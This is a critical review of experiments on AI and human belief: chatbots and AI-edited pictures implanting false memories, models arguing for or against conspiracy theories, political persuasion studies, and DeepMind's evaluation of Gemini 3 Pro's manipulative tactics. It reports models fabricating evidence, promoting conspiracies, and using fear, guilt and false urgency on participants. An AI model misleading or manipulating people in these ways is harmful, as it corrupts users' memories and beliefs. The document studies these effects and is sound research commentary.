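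AI systems can also supply a false detail without words. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024), 200 Americans spent two minutes looking at 24 pictures, including a wedding, politicians and holiday views. They played Pac-Man for two minutes and then saw a second set of visuals labelled as AI-enhanced. The researchers had used Adobe Photoshop's AI tools to change 12 of the pictures, for example by making a bride smile, adding a military vehicle or restoring melted ice. Some groups saw five-second videos generated from the pictures by another AI tool.

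Participants then answered questions about the original pictures by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "unsure". Each question came with a copy of the picture in which a mask covered the relevant part. The results for the 12 critical pictures follow.

| Second set | False | Unsure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures again | 18.9% | 15.0% | 66.2% |
| Videos of the original pictures | 23.7% | 18.2% | 58.2% |
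| Edited pictures | 31.4% | 14.7% | 53.9% |
| Videos of edited pictures | 38.7% | 17.5% | 43.8% |

The last group had 2.05 times as many false answers as the control group, or 19.8 percentage points more. The share of "unsure" answers hardly changed, so the false answers mostly replaced correct ones.

The control group, however, saw the original pictures twice. A second look strengthens memory, and the groups shown edited pictures missed that benefit for the details that had changed. Part of the 19.8-point difference may therefore reflect better memory in the control group rather than worse memory in the others. Researchers could measure that part by adding a group that saw the originals once and nothing afterwards.

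The researchers also counted two kinds of error as false memories. Some edits added an object and others removed one. Someone who agrees that they saw a military vehicle that was only in the edited version has reported something that was not there, but someone who fails to report uniforms that the edit removed may just have forgotten them.

The evidence that video further increases false memories is weaker than the abstract suggests. Videos of edited pictures produced more false answers than the edited pictures themselves, by 7.3 points, but the paper does not list this difference as statistically reliable. It does list a reliable drop in correct answers. Videos of unedited pictures, which introduced no deliberate change, did not differ reliably from the control condition.

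In other respects the design is stronger than the robbery experiment's. Participants knew they had seen both originals and altered versions, and were asked about the originals. Anyone who recognised that the smile came from the altered versions had no reason to report it, so simple compliance is a less likely explanation than it was with the police chatbot. However, people may reasonably have assumed that an "enhanced" picture still showed the same scene.

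The researchers also compared types of edit, and which type distorted memory most depends on the measure. With videos of edited pictures, changes to people led to the highest share of false answers (45.3%), while changes to the environment led to the largest increase relative to the control group (2.2 times).

### Deepfakes, robots and human partners

In *Face/Off*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) tested whether deepfakes, videos in which AI places one person's face on another's body, mislead people more than short text descriptions of the same falsehood. They told 436 people about film remakes that do not exist, such as a version of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. On average, 49% of participants reported a false memory of a remake, and many remembered it as better than the original film. The text descriptions were just as effective as the deepfakes at producing false memories.

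Given the text comparison, the 49% figure is better understood as a measure of how readily people accept that a plausible film exists than of what deepfakes can do. Loftus and colleagues describe the outcome as participants "remembering" that they had seen the remake or had at least heard of it, and having heard of a film is a much weaker claim than having seen it. Their review concludes that deepfakes can create false memories, but perhaps no more than older methods do.

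Huang, Cheng and Rajaram (2023), in *Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans*, ran a similar test with a social robot. They used a procedure from research on conversations between people, in which a partner mentions items that were never on the list the participant studied. The robot, which the researchers controlled precisely, played the partner. According to Chan and colleagues, the robot's influence was comparable to a human's, and 77% of the false words it supplied became errors in participants' memories.

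The 77% is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because people falsely recognise plausible words that nobody has suggested. *How social interactions affect emotional memory accuracy* measured such a baseline in a study where the false items came from a human partner secretly working with the researchers. Participants falsely recognised 56% of the items the partner had supplied, while a control group who had not heard them from anyone falsely recognised 32%. More than half of the misled group's rate would therefore probably have occurred without the partner. The 32% cannot be subtracted from the robot's 77%, because the two studies used different materials, but it shows how large the correction can be.

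A conversation does not always mislead people more than a text does. *False Memory ≠ False Memory* found that misinformation had significantly less effect when a human partner introduced it than when it came in a written statement. In the article experiment, the chatbot had more effect than the summary. The two results need not conflict, because a passing remark from another participant is unlike a sustained discussion with a system that seems to know the text. But they make it hard to argue that conversation itself makes misinformation more effective.

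The MIT Media Lab overstates the results of its three experiments when it writes in a summary that AI systems have an "unprecedented capacity to shape and distort human memory". None of the three compared an AI system with a person who supplied the same false details, and the robot study, which did include a comparison with humans, found similar effects. AI may still be the larger problem in practice, even if each conversation is no more misleading than a chat with another witness, because one system can talk to millions of people at little cost.

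Chan and colleagues suggest that explicit warnings might reduce the risk. In the robot study, however, frequent warnings about specific items made people more cautious in general but did not stop those items from becoming false memories. Loftus and colleagues' review describes mixed results for warnings given after the misinformation. In one study, such warnings helped when people had encountered the false detail once but not when they had encountered it several times, while a later study found benefits in both cases. Warnings may therefore work less well when a chatbot repeats a false detail in its feedback.

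### Replications and ordinary errors

As of December 2026, no independent team appears to have published a direct replication of the robbery experiment, even though its questions, code and data have been public since 2024. The December 2025 review by Loftus and colleagues relies for its evidence on chatbots and AI-edited pictures on the MIT group, whose experiments Loftus co-authored. A replication would be cheap, since the original took participants under an hour on the first day and needed no interviewers.

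*Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) is the most similar new experiment, but it addresses a different question. Its 28 participants watched a 36-second video of a robbery and, 15 minutes later, wrote a witness statement with help from one of two versions of GPT-4, neither of which had been told to mislead. Thirteen used the ordinary model. The other 15 used a version with instructions from a guide to interviewing witnesses. This version asked open questions, such as what colour a vehicle was, and avoided leading ones, such as whether it was red.

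An hour later, the participants answered 50 factual questions about the video. The average scores were 24.23 for the ordinary version and 24.20 for the guided one. Zhou and colleagues describe the two versions as equivalent, but with so few people, the data are compatible with a true difference of about three points in either direction. The scores also can't show whether GPT-4 improved or damaged memory, because no participants wrote their statements without it.

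Participants who used the ordinary version judged the intruder in the video less favourably, with an average score of 8.15 against 10.00 on a scale from 3 to 21. This was the only reliable difference among four kinds of judgement, and it only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it needs a larger study before anyone relies on it.

The experiment is most informative about how people use such a tool. Some submitted a statement that GPT-4 had written entirely, some edited its draft, and others wrote the statement themselves and asked only for help with structure or language. One participant said that the guided version had asked about shelves and clothing, which the participant would otherwise have left out. Such prompts could bring back real details or encourage guesses, and a comparison of each finished statement with the video would help to show which happened.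 (*The AI Memory Gap* (2025) studied another error, in which people misremember whether they or an AI produced a text.)

The largest gap in this research is the effect of errors that arise in ordinary use. In the robbery and article experiments, the researchers instructed the model to mislead, and no published experiment seems to measure false memories from the mistakes an AI summary contains unprompted. The harm depends on how often a summary is wrong and how often readers attribute the error to the original. Suppose that 2% of the statements in a summary are wrong, and that reading a wrong statement makes someone 30 percentage points more likely to believe it was in the original. Reading 100 statements would then add 0.6 false beliefs on average. Both numbers are invented, and the existing experiments provide evidence only about the second.

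Researchers could collect summaries from current models, mark every error against the source and test readers on those points. Real errors may differ from planted ones. An experimenter chooses false details that are plausible and easy to test, while a model's own mistake might be a wrong date that no reader notices, or a reversed conclusion that changes what the reader takes from the whole article.

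## Conversations with belief ratings before and after

Persuasion studies usually measure opinions or disputed claims instead of memories of a film. A participant usually rates a statement from 0 to 100, talks to a chatbot for a few minutes and then rates the statement again. Researchers randomly assign participants to the persuasive conversation or a comparison group. Some researchers contact everyone again weeks later.

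Random assignment already makes the groups comparable on average, so the first rating mainly adds precision. People start with very different opinions. If first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first removes 64% of the variation in the second, and a study needs only about 36 participants for every 100 it would need without the adjustment. But the first rating also gives participants a clue about which opinion the researchers want to change, and it tempts researchers to select people by their score.

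### Arguing against a conspiracy theory

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) made the design well known. The researchers asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). The researchers kept only people who had described a genuine conspiracy theory and rated it at least 50.

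In the treatment group, GPT-4 Turbo received the participant's rating and reasons and was instructed to argue against the theory over three rounds of conversation. The comparison group talked to the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the comparison group in the first study, and by 12.3 points more in the second.

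Those are the figures as first published. In 2026 *Science* attached a warning to the article. According to Phelan's summary of the warning, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Their corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, has 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second, and the overall reduction in belief is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

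### Why high scores fall without treatment

People selected for their high ratings tend to give lower ratings the next time. A rating reflects a person's usual opinion plus chance influences, such as a careless click or a news story read that morning. A group chosen for high ratings contains more people whose ratings were pushed up by chance than pushed down, and these influences will not raise the group's next ratings in the same way. Statisticians call this drop regression to the mean.

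Its expected size depends on the population average *m*, the selected group's average *x*, and the retest reliability *r*, which is the correlation between two ratings by the same people when nothing has happened to change their minds. If the average and spread of opinion in the population stay the same, and the two ratings have a straight-line relationship, the expected second score is

*m* + *r*(*x* − *m*).

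If the population average is 40, the selected group averages 80 and the reliability is 0.8, the group's expected average on the second rating is 40 + 0.8 × 40 = 72, a drop of eight points without any conversation. If the group talks to a chatbot and its average falls to 60, the before-and-after difference is 20 points, but the chatbot caused only 12 of them.

A randomised comparison group accounts for regression to the mean, which, as Kelly and Price (2005) note, affects treated and untreated groups alike. In the conspiracy experiments, belief fell by only 1.04% in the first study's comparison group and 2.94% in the second's, or at most about three points on the scale. These drops were probably small because people had just described the theory at length and rated it again within minutes, so their two ratings agreed closely.

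A secondary measure in the same experiment does show clear regression to the mean. Participants in the first study also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. In the comparison group, which had discussed none of them, average belief across all 15 rose by 1.64 points. But for the theories that a participant had rated above the midpoint beforehand, average belief in that group fell by 3.32 points. Belief in the treatment group fell by 9.39 points on the same measure, so about a third of that drop would probably have happened without the debunking conversation.

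Regression to the mean also makes the most extreme people look the most persuadable. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested AI conversations on 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. They report, as a promising sign, that those with the strongest initial beliefs changed most. People with the highest first scores would show the largest drops even if the conversation had no effect, so the pattern is evidence of persuasion only if equally strong believers in the comparison group dropped less.

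### The dispute over imagination inflation

Memory researchers had this argument a generation ago, about experiments in which people rate how likely it is that various childhood events happened to them, imagine some of the events, and then rate them all again. In a 1996 experiment by Maryanne Garry and colleagues, with two weeks between the ratings, 34% of the events that people first rated as unlikely and then imagined received a higher rating the second time. The researchers called this imagination inflation.

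In 2001 Kathy Pezdek and R. M. Eddy argued that the effect was only regression to the mean. They repeated the experiment with younger and older adults and found that low ratings rose, as before, but high ratings fell. Both changes occurred whether or not people had imagined the event, which is the pattern regression would produce.

Garry and colleagues replied that nobody had denied that regression was at work. The original experiment included control events to account for it. Ratings rose for 34% of the unlikely events that people had imagined and 25% of those they had not, and the effect of imagining was the difference. They added that Pezdek and Eddy had confused the average rating with the midpoint of the scale. Scores regress towards the average, which for these events was well below the midpoint, so some events in the lower half of the scale had little room to rise by regression alone.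 They also found that in Pezdek and Eddy's own data, ratings of unlikely events rose by an average of 1.20 points after imagining and 0.76 without it. That comparison is weak evidence because it rested on four events and a one-sided test.

The reply is correct on the main point, since regression to the mean cannot explain a difference between imagined and control events if the two sets started out alike. But the dispute also showed that much of the raw change had nothing to do with imagining. Reporting only that a third of ratings rose after people imagined the events would overstate the effect almost fourfold.

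### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

A model that can talk people out of a false belief may also be able to talk them into one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and was randomly assigned to talk with a model that argued either for it or against it.

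The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Participants' average belief in the conspiracy theory started at about 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracies just as readily, and belief changed by similar amounts, rising 11.9 points and falling 12.9. The researchers found no consistent sign that arguing against a conspiracy theory changed average belief more than arguing for it.

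None of these experiments had a comparison group that talked about something else. The researchers left one out because earlier work had found almost no change in such groups. The two groups in the first experiment can still be compared because participants were randomly assigned to them. They moved about 26 points apart, which is too much to be explained by any plausible drift.

The claim that promoting and debunking work equally well is more fragile. If ratings would have drifted down by two points whatever the model argued, then the model arguing for the theory raised belief by 15.6 points and the one arguing against it lowered belief by 10.1. The gap in effectiveness would grow from 1.5 points to 5.5, outside the reported margin of error (about −1 to 4). An upward drift would instead shift the comparison in favour of debunking. The earlier comparison groups are an imperfect guide to the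 drift here, because they consisted of believers and these participants were undecided.

Promotion made many people slightly more open to the theory, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon it, a difference that the averages also hide. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points toward disbelief, while 7% of those who heard the case for it moved that far toward belief.

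The fourth experiment randomly assigned participants to one of four newer models, all of which were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. With GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14 points among people it was supposed to convince, because it argued against the theory in 62.5% of those conversations and declined to take part in another 15.6%. The drop doesn't measure how well GPT-5.2 can promote conspiracy theories, since it seldom tried to.

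The GPT-5.2 result illustrates a general limit of the design. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that random assignment identifies the effect of being assigned to a type of conversation, but not the effect of what was said, because participants help shape that. In its example, a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll who are both assigned to an uncivil political chat are unlikely to have the same conversation. Researchers who compare conversations by how many facts or insults they contained are therefore partly comparing the participants.

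### What the comparison group leaves out

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments of this kind. In these experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model had instructions to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with that position before and after the conversation. They could stop after two turns but continued for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

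The researchers usually compared participants who talked with a model to people who had no persuasive conversation. By this measure, one version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by 11.76 percentage points and GPT-4.5 by 10.51. In two of the three studies, another group read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model instead. Conversation shifted opinion more than the message did, by 2.94 points for GPT-4o, which the researchers describe as 41% more persuasive, and by 3.60 points, or 52%, for GPT-4.5. Those figures imply that the message alone moved opinion by about seven points, roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation with these models.

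Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. A campaign deciding whether to contact voters at all needs the first, while one that already sends leaflets needs the second. A developer may care more about comparing versions of a model. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, whereas the researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than half a point on average.

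*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied candidates instead of policies. Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the researchers randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around ten points.

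These effects are larger than the typical effects of video advertisements, according to the paper's abstract. But the advertising figures come from other experiments, with different voters and questions. Participants in the new experiments had also agreed to a conversation and, according to Nature Asia (2025), knew the AI would try to persuade them. A voter at home can ignore a chatbot as easily as an advertisement. The comparison helps show what happens once someone is paying attention, but it is a poor guide to how many votes a campaign would gain from the same budget.

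The right way to test whether AI adds a new danger is to compare it with human persuaders. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 such comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the results varied widely, and sampling error could not explain about 76% of the variation. The near-zero average combines some settings in which the AI did better with others in which people did.

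A comparison of AI and human persuaders describes the models and opponents of its time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than skilled persuaders, who are a harder test than the untrained writers researchers often recruit. Text suits a language model, which can produce a page of evidence in the time a person takes to type a sentence. That is a real advantage online, but the result does not carry over to face-to-face canvassing.

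Each comparison group removes something different from the estimate:

| Comparison group | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| No persuasive conversation | The whole effect of the encounter |
| Chat about an unrelated topic | The effect of the arguments, beyond that of talking to an AI |
| Written message | What the exchange adds to a text |
| Human persuader | Whether AI persuades better than a person in the same format |
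| AI arguing the opposite side | The distance between two opposed influences |
| Web search | Whether AI leaves people better informed than the tool they might otherwise use |

Evaluations that also record behaviour, such as Google DeepMind's, face the same choice.

### When a changed belief is a mistaken one

The comparisons that use political opinions can't show that a chatbot misled anybody. Someone who moves from 40 to 50 on whether Britain should build more nuclear power stations has changed their mind, but there is no correct answer to score the change against. To show that people were misled, researchers need to use statements they know to be true or false and measure whether people judge them less accurately afterwards.

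It is best to have participants rate true statements as well as false ones, because a conversation, like a leading interview, may just make people more likely to agree with any statement. The gap between average belief in true and false statements stays the same if both rise equally and shrinks if only belief in the false ones rises.

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), a team led from the UK AI Security Institute, measured beliefs this way in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. In randomised trials, 2,858 people researched political issues with a chatbot or by searching the web. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, by about the same amount. People in these trials mostly used the chatbots to find information, so the result is reassuring about ordinary questions and does not contradict the experiments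 in which a model was used to persuade people.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured accuracy, but of what the models wrote. They used an AI system that could search the web to rate 466,769 factual claims, and found that 81% were more accurate than not. On a sample, the system's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The most persuasive instruction told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, and was 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. That instruction also made some models less accurate. With the newer version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under others.

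The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points. In those conditions the AI made 22.1 factual claims per conversation, and 29.7% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven false or dubious claims per person, compared with about one in the average conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues found little evidence that the falsehoods made the models more persuasive. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, having more inaccurate claims was not associated with greater persuasion. They also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying helps. The experiment doesn't establish the claim in the subheading of Science News'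 *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that AIs are equally persuasive whether they tell the truth or lie.

In the election experiments, models that argued for candidates on the political right made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted by Nature Asia, point out that this happened even though the models were explicitly told to be truthful. A voter who heard these claims may have come away with false beliefs about a candidate's record. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask about the claims themselves, because a rating of the candidate cannot reveal such beliefs.

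The experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues come closer to showing that people were misled, because they measured belief in a factual claim. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the participants' conspiracy theories as false and 2% as true, so people's views generally became less accurate when a model raised their belief in these theories.

The third experiment tested a simple safeguard, an instruction to argue only with accurate information. The share of clearly false claims in arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% with the ordinary GPT-4o to 5.9%. The average increase in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while arguments against the theories still lowered belief by 11 points. Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory. But even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as before.

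Even among the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguments for a conspiracy theory raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. A model can mislead a reader by mentioning a real government cover-up and leaving out the context. Fact-checking each sentence would find few errors, so measuring the accuracy of a model's claims is not enough to show whether people's beliefs are accurate afterward.

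The opposite risk is that a model told to debunk will also talk people out of true beliefs. In the 2024 experiments, a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from sample conversations as true, which is encouraging. But only 1.2% of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra programme, and the estimated effect on their belief ranged from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise. A proper test would recruit several hundred people with well-founded suspicions and give the model the same instructions.

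People's beliefs may also change more easily than what they are willing to say in public. In their fourth experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had participants write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and say how likely they were to post it. After arguments against the theory, the percentage of participants who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 points. After arguments for it, the percentage rose by less than nine points with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4, and neither rise was statistically reliable. These figures measure stated intentions, since nobody posted anything.

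### Weeks later

People who rate their belief again minutes after the conversation may still have the arguments fresh in mind or feel some pressure to agree. A later follow-up shows whether the change outlasts these influences. In the 2024 conspiracy study, belief had not measurably rebounded after ten days or two months. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand assumed that the 14% who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief, the effect was still 12.7 points.

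Changes in political opinion faded more. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the election experiments, roughly a third remained after more than a month, according to Fabio Giglietto's notes on the paper. A plausible reason is that voters keep hearing the other side during a campaign, whereas few people encounter new arguments for a conspiracy theory they have dropped. But the studies also used different samples, models and questions, so comparing them cannot establish the reason.

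A change that lasts can still be due to regression to the mean. The selected group in the earlier example has an expected score of 72 on its second rating, and if the reliability stays at 0.8, it has the same expected score a month later. Without a comparison group, this would look like a fully durable effect. Reliability usually declines over time, and if it falls to 0.6, the expected score drops to 64 and the treatment would seem to be growing stronger. Researchers therefore need to follow up the comparison group as well.

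The other difficulty is that some people drop out. If the 60% who answer a follow-up show a remaining effect of four points, and the rest kept none of it, the true average is 2.4 points. Researchers can report how the result changes under pessimistic assumptions about the missing answers. Hackenburg and colleagues assumed no change in opinion for the 2% to 4% of people who left before giving their second rating, and the main results held.

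Almost nothing is known about how long a false belief from a chatbot lasts if nobody corrects it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues could not ethically leave participants misled, so they told them straight afterwards that the model had misled them and used a second conversation to rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after the correction, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, one participant's belief that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction.

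## Manipulation evaluations that also measure behaviour and tactics

A belief rating doesn't show whether a person will act on a new opinion, or whether the chatbot changed their mind by fair means. Google DeepMind tried to measure both in its evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, which Akbulut and colleagues published in March 2026. They ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India.

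Participants began by giving a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, it was their support for a proposal such as letting police use live facial recognition in public. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one, and in health they said which of two food supplements they preferred. Chance then assigned them to one of three groups:

- The card group turned over static cards with arguments or reviews that favoured one side.
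- The non-explicit steering group talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side and instructions not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- The explicit steering group talked to Gemini when it had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

After at least five exchanges, or after reading the cards, participants gave their view again and then made two choices that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus, which was $3 in the US, to a campaign group. In finance, they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake a further $1 on their investment plan. In health, they could ask to consult a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers explained afterwards that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were invented.

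### Flips and strengthened beliefs

Akbulut and colleagues scored each change of view as yes or no. Participants who initially disagreed with the chatbot or cards counted as having flipped if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who started neutral or in agreement counted as having a strengthened belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Because the starting view determined which rule applied, random assignment still makes the three groups comparable on each measure.

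A move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, and so does a move from 5 to 95. A move from 5 to 49 does not, although it is 22 times as large as the move from 49 to 51. In the health studies, reaching 50 was enough to count as a flip. The rule for strengthening is also uneven, since a move from 98 to 99 counts and a move from 50 to 74 does not.

Crossing the midpoint clearly means that a person now favours the other side, but the number who cross depends on where people started. If a conversation moves every opponent up ten points, the share who flip will equal the share who started between 41 and 49, which could be half or only a tenth. People probably start closer to the middle when they compare two unfamiliar funds than when they consider police surveillance, so the same shift could produce more flips in finance. Average changes on the original scale would help readers check this.

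### Results by subject

The published counts give the following percentages.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
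| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues present these results mainly as odds ratios relative to the cards. Readers cannot judge the size of an effect from an odds ratio without the starting rate, because a ratio of 2 can mean a rise from 10% to 18% or from 50% to 67%. The largest ratio, 4.76, is for strengthened beliefs in finance under explicit steering. The rate there rose from 17% to 49%, which is slightly less than three times the starting rate, not nearly five times. Flips in finance had a lower ratio, 3.44, but the rise from 35% to 65% is almost as large in percentage points.

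In policy and finance, both kinds of steering changed beliefs more than the cards did. The effects on behaviour were smaller. Conversations reliably increased petition signing and the share of people who staked their bonus, but not donations, requests for advisers or purchases of supplements.

In health, non-explicit steering strengthened *fewer* beliefs than the cards (50% compared with 58%), though the difference was barely statistically significant. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. Participants in this group rated its helpfulness at 2.7 out of 5, compared with 4.3 in the policy studies, and found it more repetitive. The cards carried lively reviews presented as coming from a focus group, including one for a sleeping tablet with the headline "Out cold in 15 minutes!"

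In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the work, Helen King writes that the AI was least effective on health. That is true of Gemini's results relative to the cards, but under explicit steering, 59% of eligible participants strengthened their beliefs in health, compared with 56% in policy and 49% in finance. The order reverses in the comparison with the cards because the cards did so well in health and so badly in finance. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the cards may explain part of the pattern, so the ranking is weak evidence that people are easier to manipulate about money than about their health.

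### What the cards leave unexplained

The cards were one-sided. In the policy domain, for example, participants read either six arguments for the proposal or six against it. The full effect of talking to Gemini may therefore be larger than the table shows.

The effect of manipulation may still be smaller than that difference, because Gemini could answer questions, respond to objections and return to a point, while the cards could not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that in finance the conversation may have helped people engage with technical details. Someone who moved money after understanding the two funds would count the same as someone Gemini had frightened into moving it.

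The researchers used a chatbot with no side to promote only in simulated conversations, where another language model played the participant. Using it with people would have separated the effect of steering from the effect of conversation.

The comparison between countries has a similar gap. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 tests. In policy and health, they were more likely to sign, pay or ask for advice, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But the researchers pooled the conditions for these tests, so the results show only that people in different countries changed their views and took action at different rates. That could be equally true of people who only read cards. To show that Gemini's influence varied by country, the researchers would have to compare its advantage over the cards across countries.

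### Whose side the action was on

The paper describes the petitions in two incompatible ways. In its account of the procedure, every petition matched the participant's final view, but in its definitions of the measures, the petition matched the goal of the model or the cards.

Suppose Gemini argues for a policy, and 60 of 100 participants end up in favour and 40 against. Half of each group sign a petition that matches their own view. The rate is 50% if every signature counts and 30% if only signatures for Gemini's side count. A conversation that made people care more about the issue without changing anyone's side could raise the first rate. Only the second can measure conversion, but it also includes people who agreed with Gemini's side from the start.

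In the finance and health tasks, someone who rejected Gemini's advice and staked the bonus on the opposite plan counted the same as someone who followed the advice. The rise from 52% to 62% therefore shows that people were more willing to bet on a plan after talking to Gemini, but not that they bet on the plan Gemini recommended.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. An AI model promoted one of eight real petitions to some of them, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, and the others chatted to an AI about a neutral subject. Everyone could then sign a petition, and a signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. People who heard the case for the petition were more likely to sign than those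 who had the neutral chat, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 points in the other.

These gains came mainly from people who already supported the petition, which political scientists call mobilisation. The changes in attitude came mainly from people who did not support it, which they call persuasion. The rise from 34% to 40% for the petitions in DeepMind's evaluation may likewise include many people who needed only a prompt to act on an existing opinion.

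Hackenburg and colleagues also found no correlation between how much a version of the chatbot changed attitudes and how much it increased signing. Instructing the chatbot to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but produced the smallest increase in signatures, 16.2 points. Instructing it to combine all the strategies produced the largest, 23.7 points. In one experiment, the correlation across 15 versions was 0.05, but with so few versions the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The contrast between existing supporters and others is therefore a better reason than the missing correlation not to use attitude ratings to predict behaviour.

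Memory researchers have tied behaviour more closely to the content of a false suggestion. In 2008, Elke Geraerts and colleagues falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill in childhood. The minority who came to believe it ate fewer egg salad sandwiches, both soon afterwards and four months later. Eating less of that particular food is good evidence that the suggestion affected behaviour, but it can't show whether people remembered the illness or only believed it had happened, since either could lead them to avoid the sandwiches.

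Experiments on fake news more often measure intentions than behaviour. Ciara Greene and Gillian Murphy reported in 2021 that people who read an invented story about problems with a planned COVID-19 contact-tracing app were about 5% less willing to download it. Several other invented stories had no measurable effect on people's intentions. A stated intention is weaker evidence than an action, though in this case it concerned the same app as the false story.

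### Counting manipulative tactics

DeepMind measured Gemini's propensity to manipulate, meaning how often it tried, by looking for eight tactics in its responses:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning another group
- raising doubts about other people or institutions
- raising doubts about the participant's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

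A second language model judged every response in the policy studies. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, most commonly fear, guilt and maligning others. Under non-explicit steering, Gemini used these tactics without being told to. But it was still told to win people over, so 8.8% is not an estimate of how often it manipulates people in ordinary use.

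The percentages also count responses rather than people, and each participant saw at least five responses. If tactics occurred independently, 37% of people in the non-explicit group and 84% in the explicit group would see at least one tactic across five responses. Tactics probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures, but the share of people exposed could still be several times the share of responses that contain a tactic.

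The researchers tested the judge on a set of clear examples labelled by academic experts, and it was right 94.8% of the time. The experts' labels matched 92.8% of its positive labels (precision), and it detected 93.8% of the tactics the experts had identified (recall).

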